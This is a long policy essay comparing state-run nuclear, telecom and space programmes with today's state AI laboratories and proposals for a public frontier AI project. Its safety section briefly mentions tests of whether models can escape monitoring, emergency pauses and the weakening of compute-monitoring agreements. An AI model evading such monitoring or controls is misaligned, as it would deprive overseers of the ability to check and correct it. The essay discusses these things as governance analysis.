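In December 2009 KEPCO beat a French group and an American-Japanese one to an order from the United Arab Emirates for four APR-1400s, worth about $20 billion. Abu Dhabi had plenty of money and no political reason to prefer Korea, so this is one of the clearest cases of a state-owned nuclear enterprise selling to a buyer that was free to choose. The first reactor began supplying electricity in 2020, three years late, and all four were in service by September 2024. In June 2025 a KEPCO subsidiary signed a contract for two reactors in the Czech Republic, after beating EDF.

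KEPCO's profit on the Emirates project is doubtful. In 2025 the subsidiary that will build the Czech reactors took KEPCO to arbitration over more than $1 billion in extra costs. Westinghouse, which had acquired Combustion Engineering's technology, also claimed that Korea could not export the design without its consent. They settled in January 2025, and Korean newspapers reported that Korea had agreed to buy hundreds of millions of dollars in goods and services from Westinghouse for each reactor it exports. As with Qualcomm's royalties on telephones, Korea had to keep paying because it had started from another company's technology.

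The close ties between Korean companies caused another problem. In 2012 and 2013 investigators found that suppliers had forged safety certificates for thousands of parts, and the authorities had to shut several reactors while workers replaced the parts. A customer that owns its engineering firm and buys from the same few suppliers for decades can build quickly, but it may stop checking their work carefully.

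### Russia and China: the best case for state ownership

Russia formed Rosatom in 2007 from its nuclear ministry and the companies under it. Rosatom designs, builds, fuels and operates reactors, and in mid-2025 it was building about twenty in seven foreign countries, far more than any competitor. All are versions of the VVER, a PWR that Soviet engineers began developing in the 1950s.

Russian loans explain many of the sales. Russia agreed to lend Bangladesh 90 per cent of the cost of its first nuclear plant, Egypt 85 per cent and Hungary up to 80 per cent. In Turkey, Rosatom is paying for the plant and will recover the money by selling electricity. A private company could rarely offer such terms, so these orders reflect Russia's financial strength as well as the reactor's quality. China's orders are better evidence of that quality. China has its own designs and could borrow at home, yet since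 the 1990s it has bought eight large VVERs for two sites.

The Soviet system also produced the RBMK, the reactor type that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986. The laboratory that designed it was an extreme example of one that its customers could not question. The designers had known for years that the reactor could become unstable at low power, but they did not warn its operators.

China has built reactors faster than any other country in recent years. Its state-owned companies operated nearly sixty reactors in 2025 and were building about thirty more, roughly half of all those under construction worldwide. Shangwei Liu and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that Chinese construction costs had halved in the 2000s and then held steady, unlike those in France or the United States.

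China first imported almost every major type of reactor. The French 900 MW design, which was based on a Westinghouse design, became the basis for a long domestic series, and two state companies later developed it into the Hualong One. These companies own and operate most of the plants they build, and they compete with each other for sites. They have sold power reactors abroad only to Pakistan, which relied on Chinese loans. Their construction record is very strong, but they are still weak at selling reactors on the open market.

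### Could the operator say no?

One hypothesis, based on France and Britain, is that a public nuclear programme does well when the organisation that builds and runs the reactors can overrule the laboratory that designs them.

| Case | Could the operator refuse the laboratory's design? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| France, first five series | Yes, and EDF did | 54 reactors; nine exports of the earliest type |
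| France, N4 | In principle, but EDF gave way | Four slow reactors; no exports |
| Britain, AGR | On paper | Seven late stations; no exports |
| Canada, CANDU | Largely, since Ontario Hydro shared the design work | Twelve exports, then no new customers |
| India | No | Far below forecast; no exports |
| Korea | Yes | Steady construction; sales to the Emirates and the Czech Republic |
| Russia | No, both belong to Rosatom | Most exports, many on credit |
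| China | Partly, since the operators had several designs to choose from | Fastest construction; exports only to Pakistan |

Most of the cases in the table fit this pattern. The comparison within France is the most useful, because the country, the utility and the basic reactor type stayed the same while the CEA's influence grew. The British case shows that a legal right to choose is not enough. The CEGB had that right in 1965, but it had lost Hinton and relied on the UKAEA's data.

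Russia does not fit this pattern, at least at home, where it has no independent operator. But Rosatom's foreign customers can refuse its designs, and Finland cancelled an order in 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine. It may be enough that some important buyer can refuse. Rosatom has also kept improving one type of reactor for half a century, which may make up for the lack of an independent operator.

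A simpler explanation is that the successful countries all chose the PWR. They could draw on American experience, buy parts from many suppliers and sell to customers who already trusted the design, while Britain and India had to solve their problems almost alone. There are counterexamples, since the CANDU sold abroad without being a PWR, and the N4 and the EPR were PWRs that went badly. But the two explanations are hard to separate, because the operators who overruled their laboratories usually did so to buy an American PWR.

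Kelsey offers a third explanation, that Britain failed because it tried to beat the United States. The UKAEA had much of what people admire in NASA, including generous funding, independence, an inspiring goal and private contractors for construction. Kelsey thinks the AGR might have sold abroad without American competition. France and Korea faced the same competitor but licensed its technology instead of trying to beat it, and both later sold reactors against American bids.

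## AI laboratories that states already run

A reactor programme ties a country to one design for decades. Japan made a similar commitment in AI in the 1980s, when it set a ten-year research plan and built specialised computers around it. Several states now run their own AI laboratories, and some of their models have been tested in the same way as private firms' models.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

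In April 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry set up a research centre in Tokyo called ICOT to develop a "fifth generation" of computers that could reason, translate and understand speech. The government had spent just over 50 billion yen (about $400 million) on it by 1992. ICOT began with about 40 young researchers, most on loan from the electronics companies that built its machines.

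The project relied on logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. From the facts that Ann is Ben's mother and Ben is Carla's father, and a rule defining a grandmother, it can conclude that Ann is Carla's grandmother. With thousands of rules, the computer has to search through a huge number of possible steps. ICOT therefore wanted special hardware with many processors searching at once. Its largest machine had 512 processors.

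The machines worked, but manufacturers of ordinary workstations sold far more computers and could afford to improve them every year. Those workstations soon ran logic programs fast enough for most purposes. Meanwhile, many AI researchers turned to neural networks, which learn from examples instead of rules written by people, and that work led to today's language models.

People still disagree about whether the project failed. In 1992 the ministry offered ICOT's software free to anyone, which critics took as a sign that nobody would pay for it. Defenders replied that the project's purpose was research and that it had built the parallel machines it planned. The project also trained many Japanese computer scientists and influenced work abroad on parallel programming, but it produced almost nothing that customers chose to buy.

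Logic programming was a minority interest in 1982, so the project does not fit well as a case of officials funding what already looks successful, which is how Gopal and Manjunath cite it. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who pushed for logic programming, was a computer scientist and became ICOT's research director. Experts were in charge and still backed a method that others overtook. Changing course would have been expensive, since the language, the hardware and the companies' work all followed from the first decision.

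The United States put $1 billion into its Strategic Computing Initiative between 1983 and 1993, and Britain began its Alvey Programme in 1984, in both cases partly because the government feared that Japan's project would succeed.

### Who owns and runs today's laboratories

The table lists the main public bodies working on large AI models and the largest model each has released. Size is only a rough guide to ability, because many recent models use only a small part of their parameters to process each word.

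| Body | Owner or main funder | Largest model | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology Innovation Institute (TII) | Abu Dhabi government | Falcon 180B, 180 billion parameters, September 2023 | Up to 4,096 GPUs |
| Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI (MBZUAI) | Abu Dhabi government | K2 Horizon, 375 billion, September 2026 | Research sites in Abu Dhabi, Paris and Silicon Valley |
| Beijing Academy of AI | Beijing city and China's science ministry | Wu Dao 2.0, 1.75 trillion, June 2021 | More than 100 researchers on the model |
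| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Chinese central and city governments | Intern-S1-Pro, about 1 trillion, February 2026 | 5 trillion tokens of extra training for its 2025 predecessor |
| China Mobile | Chinese state | JT-4.1 Flash, 236 billion, July 2026 | Company revenue of about 1 trillion yuan a year |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Swiss federal universities | Apertus, 70 billion, September 2025 | About 6 million GPU-hours |
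| BharatGen | Indian government, through IIT Bombay | Param2, 17 billion, February 2026 | 9.9 billion rupees (about $112 million) from the IndiaAI Mission |
| Sber | Russian state, which holds just over half | GigaChat 3 Ultra, 702 billion, November 2025 | Company profit of about 1.6 trillion roubles in 2024 |

A token is the piece of text, often part of a word, that a model reads at one time. A GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour.

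TII, the Beijing academy and the Shanghai laboratory exist mainly to do research. MBZUAI, the Swiss universities and IIT Bombay also teach, so their models are partly a way to train students. China Mobile and Sber are state-owned enterprises with large revenues, so they do not have to ask a ministry to fund each GPU purchase. They can also offer their models to millions of existing customers.

China Telecom, another state-owned enterprise, announced in 2024 that it had trained a trillion-parameter model entirely on Chinese-made chips. Using domestic chips served national policy, because American export rules limit China's access to the best foreign chips, but it probably made the engineers' work harder.

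G42, the Abu Dhabi technology group, is harder to classify. In the same essay, Joshi calls it both state-owned and private. Its chairman is the country's national security adviser, a member of the ruling family, and its investors include an Abu Dhabi state fund and Microsoft. Joshi also credits it with Falcon, but TII developed that model. G42 has worked with MBZUAI on other models, including the Arabic model Jais. G42, the American chip company Cerebras and the university jointly announced K2 Think V2, a 70-billion-parameter model, according to MBZUAI (2026).

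Joshi reports that the United Arab Emirates has spent $148 billion on AI at home and abroad since the start of 2024. That figure covers far more than research, so it is a poor measure of what the models cost. The country still depends on American chips and has accepted American security rules to get them.

By contrast, the US Department of Energy is using private frontier models rather than trying to replace them in its Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered in November 2025. The department has 17 national laboratories with about 40,000 scientists and technical staff, and contractors run 16 of them, including Los Alamos. Genesis connects the laboratories' scientific data and supercomputers, which include some of the world's largest, with AI. Its partners include Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and NVIDIA. The models it is developing are for science rather than general-purpose use.

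### Falcon after 2023

Falcon is the clearest case of a state laboratory's model ranking first among open models. In 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, ranked open models by average score on tests of general knowledge, school science and common sense. Falcon-40B topped the list in May, and Falcon 180B topped it in September. TII trained the larger model on 3.5 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 GPUs rented from Amazon.

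The ranking left out closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which had come out that March and was stronger. Within months, smaller open models from private firms such as Mistral in France and Alibaba in China performed about as well as Falcon 180B and cost much less to run. TII then turned to smaller models too, and the largest in its 2025 Falcon-H1 family had 34 billion parameters.

Aletihad (2026), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reports that the first four generations of Falcon each ranked first in the world in their categories. A model can lead among those of its own size and still be far behind the best. Allcock (2026), in *TII Introduces Falcon H1R 7B, a High-Reasoning AI Model Built for Efficiency*, describes a model with 7 billion parameters designed to save memory and energy. According to Opper's *Falcon-H1R-7B*, it correctly answered 80 per cent of the questions from a 2025 mathematics competition,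 an impressive result for its size. But it scored only 2 per cent on a test of long tasks in a computer terminal, and it ranked 351st of 524 models overall.

TII had good reasons to switch to small models, which can run on cheap equipment and are all that many buyers need. But after showing in 2023 that it could train a very large model, the institute did not build a series of better ones, whereas Korea built a series of better telephone exchanges.

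### How far behind they are

The research firm Artificial Analysis runs many models through the same tests of coding, science, office work and knowledge, and combines the results into an index scored out of 100. It replaced the index with a harder version in October 2026. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, so the table uses only the earlier one, which covers more of the public models.

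| Model | Developer | Score | Points behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading closed model | Private American company | 58 | 0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, private | 55 | 3 |
| JT-4.1 Flash | China Mobile | 34 | 24 |
| K2 Horizon | MBZUAI | 31 | 27 |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | TII | 8 | 50 |

Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives the score for Moonshot, a Beijing start-up. Its *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do JT-4.1 Flash 236B A21B (Reasoning)* gives China Mobile's, and its *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B* gives the university's. K2 Horizon did well against open models of similar size, whose median score was 18. Its model card, *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, describes it as competitive with closed frontier models on tasks that require tools, but a gap of 27 points does not support that as a general description.

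The harder version of the index separates the leaders more clearly. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58, GPT-6 Astra 57 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 46. Artificial Analysis' *JT-4.1 Flash 236B A21B* gives China Mobile's model a score of 19, against a median of 31 for comparable models. China Mobile had published neither the model's parameters nor an interface for outside programmers, so foreign customers could not easily choose it, regardless of its quality.

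A gap in points is hard to convert into months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models by how long ago a closed model first reached the same level, and puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind in early December. Epoch AI, using its own index, finds that the best open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026.

If Kimi's 12-point gap on the newer index represents a lag of 93 days, China Mobile's 39-point gap represents about ten months. On the earlier index, where Kimi was only 3 points behind, the same calculation puts China Mobile about two years behind and K2 Horizon slightly further. These are rough limits because AI does not improve by a fixed number of points each month, but even ten months is more than three times Kimi's lag.

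Individual tests suggest similar lags for two of the other laboratories. In January 2026, Falcon-H1R correctly answered 66 per cent of a set of graduate-level science questions, a score that OpenAI's o1-preview had beaten 16 months earlier. When the Swiss universities released Apertus, it roughly matched Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on general language tests. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, was then 14 months old and had never been the strongest available.

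Private companies can also lag far behind the leaders. Mistral Large 4, from Europe's best-known AI company, scored only 26 on the newer index. Mistral and the public laboratories have far less computing power than the American leaders, which probably explains part of the gap. The comparison covers only three public developers and leaves out Sber, BharatGen and the Shanghai laboratory.

### The Chinese pattern

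One common account of China's success is that public institutes train people and publish research, while private firms build the leading models. Two 2026 rankings support the second half. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) listed models from Moonshot, the phone maker Xiaomi and DeepSeek as the three best open-weight models in April 2026. The top tier in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), based on votes by people who compared answers, included no public laboratories, only four American companies and two Chinese ones, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

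The Beijing Academy of AI's Wu Dao 2.0 was among the largest models in the world in 2021. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua University professor who led the project, had helped found Zhipu in 2019, and Zhipu's GLM models are now among the strongest with publicly available weights. Yang Zhilin, who also worked on Wu Dao, founded Moonshot in 2023. The academy has since put more of its effort into robotics, models that handle images, and tools for searching text.

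DeepSeek's success is harder to credit to state AI institutes. The company grew out of a hedge fund, which paid for its computers, and hired many young researchers from Chinese universities. Those universities are public, so the state paid for much of the researchers' education, but DeepSeek does not seem to have needed a special AI institute. There is therefore good evidence that Chinese firms drew on publicly trained people, but much weaker evidence that institutes such as the Beijing academy caused their success.

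Knowledge also passes from the firms to the public laboratories. The Shanghai laboratory built its scientific model Intern-S1 on Alibaba's Qwen. Abu Dhabi's MBZUAI also built its first K2 Think on Qwen, as Dataconomy's *MBZUAI unveils K2 Think reasoning model based on Qwen 2.5* reports, but moved the second version to its own base model in January 2026. Sber used methods that DeepSeek had published. A public laboratory can save a great deal of money by starting from a strong model that a private company gives away, but it then has little chance of overtaking that company.

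China Mobile is the most telling case, because it has money, customers and access to the same universities as Moonshot. It has also been active, releasing a model with 35 billion parameters in May 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *JT-35B-Flash*, and one almost seven times as large in July. Its lower scores could reflect weaker researchers, pressure to use Chinese chips or a decision to concentrate on its own telephone business. These causes would need different remedies, and test scores don't show which is responsible.

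China's private AI firms also have some state backing. Several city governments, for example, have invested in Zhipu. In AI, as in telephone exchanges, China's record is better evidence for giving public money to competing firms than for running a single state laboratory.

### India's subsidised companies

The IndiaAI Mission mainly helps model developers pay for computing power and does not employ their researchers, so it is not a state laboratory. By August 2026 it had selected 20 proposals for new models, 12 for large models that handle more than text and eight for small language models. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that the applicants keep the intellectual property.

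Many of the recipients are start-ups. Sarvam AI has released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, Gnani.AI has released a speech-to-speech model, and Avataar has released a model that generates videos. The main exception is BharatGen, a group of public universities led by IIT Bombay. Its largest model is about a sixth the size of Sarvam's largest, although the mission has promised it far more money than most other applicants.

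The mission allotted Sarvam 4,096 GPUs for six months. Running continuously, they would have supplied about three times the GPU-hours that the Swiss universities needed for Apertus. That was enough for serious work, though tiny compared with what the leading American companies use. Another 237 projects share 9.3 million GPU-hours, an average of about 39,000 each, enough for experiments and small models.

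In November 2026 Chariot, one of the first four teams the mission chose, released a language model and a speech model. Ordinary tokenizers split Indian languages into many more tokens than English, which makes a model slower and more expensive to use. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports that Chariot represents 1,012 characters from 12 Indian scripts with 350 shared letters, and needs up to 2.5 times fewer tokens than OpenAI's tokenizer. Chariot found that this improved performance in Indian languages by 5 to 8 per cent for the same computing power.

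The arrangement resembles NASA's cargo programme more than C-DOT, but the IndiaAI Mission has no order to offer comparable to NASA's order for cargo flights. Success would support the case for subsidies, but failure would not show that a public laboratory would do badly.

### Other aims: languages, openness and science

Public laboratories often say they set out to build good models for local languages, models that anyone can inspect, or tools for scientists, rather than to beat OpenAI. This is a fair objection to judging them by a single ranking. Raschka points out that the newer version of the Artificial Analysis index consists mainly of tasks in English and does not fully measure ability in other languages.

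TII has the best test results on language. Its largest Falcon-H1 Arabic model has 34 billion parameters and scored 75.36 per cent on Arabic tests, more than models over twice its size from Meta and Alibaba, according to The Week (2026). That is an achievement, since a smaller model costs less to run. However, both rival models dated from 2024, and the result does not show whether Falcon handles Arabic better than the newest closed models, which a bank or ministry in the Gulf could rent instead.

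Counterpoint Research also ranked Falcon H1 first among "sovereign" language models. Middle East AI News' *Falcon H1 tops new global sovereign AI index* lists the ranking's four criteria: government-led ownership, building the model from scratch, depth in the local language and large-scale use. Because the ranking awards points for state ownership, it is not evidence that state ownership produces better models.

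Public laboratories have met the aim of openness more clearly than any other. Most companies that publish a model's parameters keep its training data secret, so outsiders cannot repeat the work or check what the model learned from. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index* gives its highest score, 89 out of 100, to both Apertus and K2 Think V2. Swiss AI's *Apertus 70B 2509* describes Apertus as an attempt to extend what fully open, multilingual models can do. Swiss universities trained it on text in more than 1,000 languages and left out websites whose owners had objected to such use.

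MBZUAI's *K2-V2* presents the university's model as the only fully open alternative to the Chinese systems. It overlooks the Olmo models, which also score 89 and come from the Allen Institute for AI, a private non-profit organisation in Seattle. A state can pay for openness that a profit-seeking company would avoid, but it does not have to own the laboratory. The university now calls K2 Horizon the largest fully open release in history, although its model card still listed the training data and code as forthcoming.

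Evidence of Apertus's use is limited. Swiss AI's Hugging Face page showed about 8,200 recent downloads of the newest large version. Downloads are a weak measure of use because a single one can serve a whole hospital or town council, or only one curious student. The figure suggests interest from specialists but not yet from a large public.

Joshi describes wider use in India, where rural patients can get medical advice and book appointments through WhatsApp using Sarvam's models. Use by people who had no such service before is good evidence of a local need, but Sarvam is a private company, so the example supports the subsidy more than public ownership. Counterpoint gives Falcon credit in its ranking for large-scale use, but use by state agencies would show little about whether customers with a choice prefer it.

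Scientific models should be judged by whether they help researchers discover things they would otherwise have missed. The Genesis Mission and the Shanghai laboratory have the strongest case here, because public institutions already hold much of the data and employ the scientists who can check the results. A model that answers questions in a local language or drafts letters for a ministry should be compared with the best private model adapted to the same task at the same cost, but few of these laboratories have published such a comparison.

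## How far AI resembles telephone exchanges, rockets and reactors

Most state-run AI laboratories are too young to show whether public ownership works in AI. Proposals for new ones therefore rely on older cases in telecommunications, space and nuclear energy, which are a useful guide only where conditions in AI are similar.

### Seven conditions compared

For a public body, AI's main advantage over telephone exchanges, rockets and reactors is that a failed trial costs less. India pays its manufacturers about $20 million for a PSLV rocket, and loses all of it if one motor fails. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) prices 100,000 GPU-hours at about $150,000, so an experiment that needs 1,000 GPU-hours costs around $1,500. Full-scale training costs far more, but engineers can monitor it, stop it and restart from a saved copy. A public laboratory could afford thousands of small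 experiments if its funders accepted that most would fail.

AI methods also spread quickly, which helps any organisation that is behind. The best open-weight model was about three months behind the closed ones in early December 2026, whereas India needed two decades to master the cryogenic engine. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) describes hiring from leading companies as a more or less legal form of industrial espionage, because researchers bring their employers' techniques with them. Leicht expects such hiring to transfer less knowledge as companies keep their teams apart. A public body that took the lead would also soon lose it as its own methods spread.

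The fast pace of new products puts a state body at a disadvantage in AI. Tan and colleagues contrast aircraft, which took decades to develop and replace, with AI models, which companies release every quarter. Korea's first large telephone exchange entered commercial service ten years after ministers decided to build it, and later versions still sold widely abroad. An AI laboratory that waited a year for budget approval would fall about four releases behind.

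State telephone companies could guarantee a market because each bought nearly all the exchanges in its country. AI services have hundreds of millions of users, so governments cannot guarantee a market in the same way, and Tan and colleagues conclude that they will have to help with computing power and researchers instead. Government support does not attract the public either. In July 2025, Le Chat, the chatbot from the French company Mistral, had less than 4 per cent of the market in France, while ChatGPT had about 80 per cent worldwide. The lack of a guaranteed buyer would hurt a new laboratory at first, but it would also keep the laboratory from repeating what System X's engineers did, which was to design for one customer's peculiarities.

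Frontier AI has a less clear goal than landing a person on the Moon, since even the leading developers disagree about how to measure progress. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports, for example, that three successive Claude models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of ability. A company can still judge its success by sales, but a public laboratory with no customers would need a target that parliament could check. If that target were badly chosen, the laboratory could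 meet it with a mediocre model.

Pay is a greater obstacle than it was in any of the older fields. Leicht estimates that a new frontier project would have to offer about 150 senior researchers $5 million to $8 million a year each. Another 3,000 technical staff would cost $40 billion over four years, or more than $3 million each per year, because the project would have to pay them in cash instead of shares. These are rough guesses, and the $10 billion that Leicht budgets for the senior researchers is at least twice their combined salaries. But even a quarter of these sums would far exceed civil service pay, and C-DOT lost up to a fifth of its staff in a year to employers who offered much less than that.

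A state that needs advanced chips depends on another country to sell them, as India did when it needed cryogenic engines. Leicht thinks a frontier project would need about 3 million advanced chips, nearly eighty times as many as India has in its shared pool. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-supplied developers had less than half of the world's AI computing power, but much of the rest already serves cloud customers and recommendation systems. A government can speed up planning permission and power lines for a data centre, but it can do little if the country that controls the chips refuses to sell them.

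### What India's computing power and budget would buy

ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports that the Indian government has approved 93.18 lakh (9.318 million) subsidised GPU-hours for 237 projects. The amount of training this allows depends on the chips. An H100, a widely used NVIDIA chip, can do about 10^15 calculations a second in theory and perhaps 4×10^14 in real training. If all the hours were on chips of this class, the total would be:

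9.318 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 4×10^14 operations per second ≈ 1.3×10^25 operations

The table compares this with two figures for American models.

| | Operations | H100 hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 237 Indian projects | 5.7×10^22 | 39,000 |
| All 237 projects together | 1.3×10^25 | 9.3 million |
| Upper limit for most Claude models of 2026 | 10^26 | 69 million |
| Estimate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 9.4×10^26 | 650 million |

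The limit for Claude comes from Kaplan's statement, as Radar Digital reports it. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the limit covers both stages of training and that Anthropic said many of the models used "considerably less". Our World in Data's estimate for GPT-6 Astra is the highest for any model. At Tan and colleagues' price for a GPU-hour, 10^26 operations would cost about $100 million and GPT-6 Astra's training about $1 billion, though newer chips would reduce both sums.

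Together, all 237 Indian projects therefore have between an eighth and a seventh of the computing power that Anthropic gives as the limit for one model. The total apparently leaves out the start-up Sarvam AI, whose 4,096 GPUs could supply another 2.6×10^25 operations in six months. A single team with all of this computing power might be able to train a strong model.

But the figure for Claude covers only training the models. Experiments and the AI agents that now write much of a company's code need more computing power. Kaplan also attributes the low figure to rapid improvement in algorithms. That is encouraging for a public laboratory that can learn the new methods, but one that cannot would need far more chips to get the same result.

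The difference in spending is larger still. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) puts the IndiaAI Mission's budget at 10,372 crore rupees, or about $1.25 billion over five years. Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025, according to CFG's *Building CERN for AI*. Fortune put the company's planned capital spending for 2026 at about $170 billion, which is more than India's five-year budget every three days.

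Microsoft's data centres also serve paying customers, so a laboratory would not need to match the whole sum. Epoch AI reports that investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion for a single set of Google chips for Anthropic. That may be a better comparison, and it is about 28 times the Indian budget.

Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, objects that more than 40 per cent of the mission's money goes on computing power, which gets cheaper every year without subsidy, and argues that India should invest in data in its own languages. But lower prices do not make frontier models easier to match, because the amount of computing used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. Sahdev's advice suits a country that wants good models in its own languages better than one that wants to match OpenAI.

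### Designs for a new public body

The main proposals borrow from different institutions.

| Design | Who would own or control it | What it borrows |
|---|---|---|
| CERN for AI | European governments and close partners | CERN's pooled national funding and DARPA's independent programme managers |
| Airbus for AI | National laboratories and companies, with state investment | Airbus's shared product and division of work between countries |
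| US national project | The American government, perhaps with allies | The Manhattan Project's central control |
| Contractor-run laboratory | The government, with a private firm or university as employer | Los Alamos's legal form |
| Public option | A state company or regulated utility | The affordable universal service of water and electricity companies |

CFG, a European think tank, wants €30 billion to €35 billion for the first three years of a CERN for AI. Its proposed design is closer to DARPA than to CERN, Europe's particle physics laboratory. Programme directors would choose and fund outside research, while in-house teams would handle sensitive work and the largest models. Member countries would keep ultimate control through a board and could overrule the two groups of experts advising on the mission and on the release of models. The experts would still have a good deal of authority,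 as Gopal and Manjunath recommend.

Tan and colleagues want existing laboratories and companies to build a single product together, which each country would adapt and run for its own people. They advise starting with four laboratories and setting no permanent national quotas, which would spare the company the problems geographic return has caused in European rocketry. They also want clear milestones and a planned shutdown if the company fails. These measures are a sensible answer to the soft budget constraint, but the governments that founded the company would have to enforce them.

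An August 2025 financial forecast that investors were losing interest in frontier training, and that a consortium would immediately become a global contender, now looks wrong. Anthropic alone has since raised tens of billions of dollars, so any new competitor would face richer companies than expected.

The idea of an American national project gained attention in 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, prefers a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. The partnership would begin with a pilot project, grow if the pilot went well, and gradually absorb the companies' own efforts.

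A contractor-run laboratory could avoid civil service pay scales, as Los Alamos does, but choosing the contractor would be difficult. A university may never have trained a frontier model, and an AI company could use what it learned there in its own products. DuPont was a safer choice for the Manhattan Project because it wanted to leave nuclear work when the war ended.

A public option would sell access to its models alongside private services. Tan and colleagues suggest it could work like a utility, with a regulator allowing it a fixed return on its data centres in exchange for affordable access for everyone. They would write off the investment over two or three years, because a model becomes obsolete much faster than a dam. Bell Labs had similarly steady funding, but the telephone subscribers who funded it had no other company to switch to. Users of a public AI service could switch to ChatGPT,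 leaving taxpayers to pay for the public service's mistakes.

### Objections to building one

Cost is the most obvious objection. Leicht estimates that a serious attempt to reach the frontier would cost about $500 billion over four years. More than half would go on chips and data centres, and another $80 billion on energy subsidies and other payments to keep the support of voters and industries. CFG's proposal would cost roughly a tenth as much per year. That may pay for useful research into reliable AI, but if Leicht is even roughly right, it is too little to compete with the leading American companies.

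Higher pay alone would not solve the staffing problem. CFG notes that hiring restrictions have hampered other European institutions. Leicht adds that good researchers choose projects based on the judgement of the people in charge and how freely those people can act on it. If ministers could overrule a laboratory's scientists, it might struggle to recruit even with a large budget.

The legal difficulties depend on the design. An American government could try to use the Defense Production Act, which lets it control the supply of materials and require companies to accept defence contracts. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) explains in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that this might give the state most of the chips it needs without formal nationalisation, but that its feasibility is contested, especially without support from Congress or the courts. For Europe, CFG recommends a joint undertaking,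 an existing form of EU research partnership, as a way to start quickly. Public laboratories also tend to be more cautious than companies about copyright, which limits their training data.

Slow purchasing does more damage in AI than it did in nuclear power. Sahdev points out that a GPU is outdated within a few years, so a two-year tender could use up much of its useful life. Tan and colleagues cite the American defence department, whose long procurement process has delayed its use of new technology. An agency can buy more simply, as NASA did in its cargo programme, but NASA had one clear task to pay for.

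A public project could also harm a country's existing firms. Under Leicht's proposal, the project would buy roughly half of the AI sector in the participating countries for about $25 billion, use its staff and technology, and discard its company structures. Leicht also accepts that governments might have to push domestic firms to use the project's models. This might be tolerable if those models were as good as foreign ones, but if they were worse, the whole economy would repeat China Mobile's experience with TD-SCDMA. Tan and colleagues warn that even ordinary subsidies can create firms that cannot survive without them.

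### Safety and the concentration of power

Some people would accept a less capable laboratory if it were safer. A company that delays a model may lose customers and investors to a competitor, while a public body can wait without going bankrupt. The public body could also share its safety research, and voters could remove the government that supervised it.

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should bring frontier AI under government control, but describes how such a project could reduce the risks. Technical staff as well as leaders could order an emergency pause. Work could continue past fixed checkpoints only if the project made a positive case that the next stage was safe. A board of technical experts, with legal powers from Congress, would decide whether to train each new model.

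Urgent warnings would travel through a channel modelled on CRITIC, an American system for intelligence reports. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time these reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

The need to protect AI models from theft is another argument for state involvement. RAND, an American research organisation, defines five levels of security for these models. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no company had reached the third level, which should stop criminal gangs but not the most capable governments. Companies will probably need help from intelligence agencies to keep those governments out, though a state can provide that help without owning the company.

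Private companies can also agree to slow down. Pachocki wants them to adopt common limits, with each company passing a limit only when it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan has offered to work on shared measures. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic would rather combine independent evaluators inside the companies with tests of what the finished models can do, whether they can escape monitoring and how much AI contributes to developing new systems. A company under pressure could abandon such voluntary promises, but a government could make them legally binding. The need to slow down is therefore a better argument for regulation than for state ownership.

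The main danger of state ownership is that the government that controls the army and police would also control the most capable AI. Hastings-Woodhouse lists an internal seizure of power among the crises that a national project should plan for. Elections are a weaker check than they appear, because such a project would keep much of its work secret from voters.

A national project could also make other states hurry even if it achieved little, as Japan's Fifth Generation project did in the 1980s. A government that joins an AI race may lose the freedom to pause, which was what made public ownership attractive.

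India's nuclear programme and the Chernobyl reactor are also discouraging examples of states regulating themselves. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes internal auditors and a separate team to measure risks, independent of the people managing them. They would help, but they would still work for the same government as the laboratory.

Belfield thinks a project shared by several allies would be more legitimate and less threatening than one run by a single country or company. The argument assumes that frontier training will continue to need data centres large and visible enough for governments to monitor, and Belfield accepts that it would be weaker if algorithms improved a great deal. Algorithms have since improved that much. In 2024 Belfield described a training run of 10^26 operations as larger than any yet carried out, but two years later most new Claude models needed less. As backslashN points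 out, this weakens any agreement that depends on monitoring large clusters of chips. Even a well-run allied project might be unable to stop others from building similar models.

### The case for adapting existing models

A middle power (a country with a substantial economy but no frontier AI company) can download an open-weight model and train it further on its own languages and tasks, which is much cheaper. Tan and colleagues recommend that their public company begin this way because many good open models already exist.

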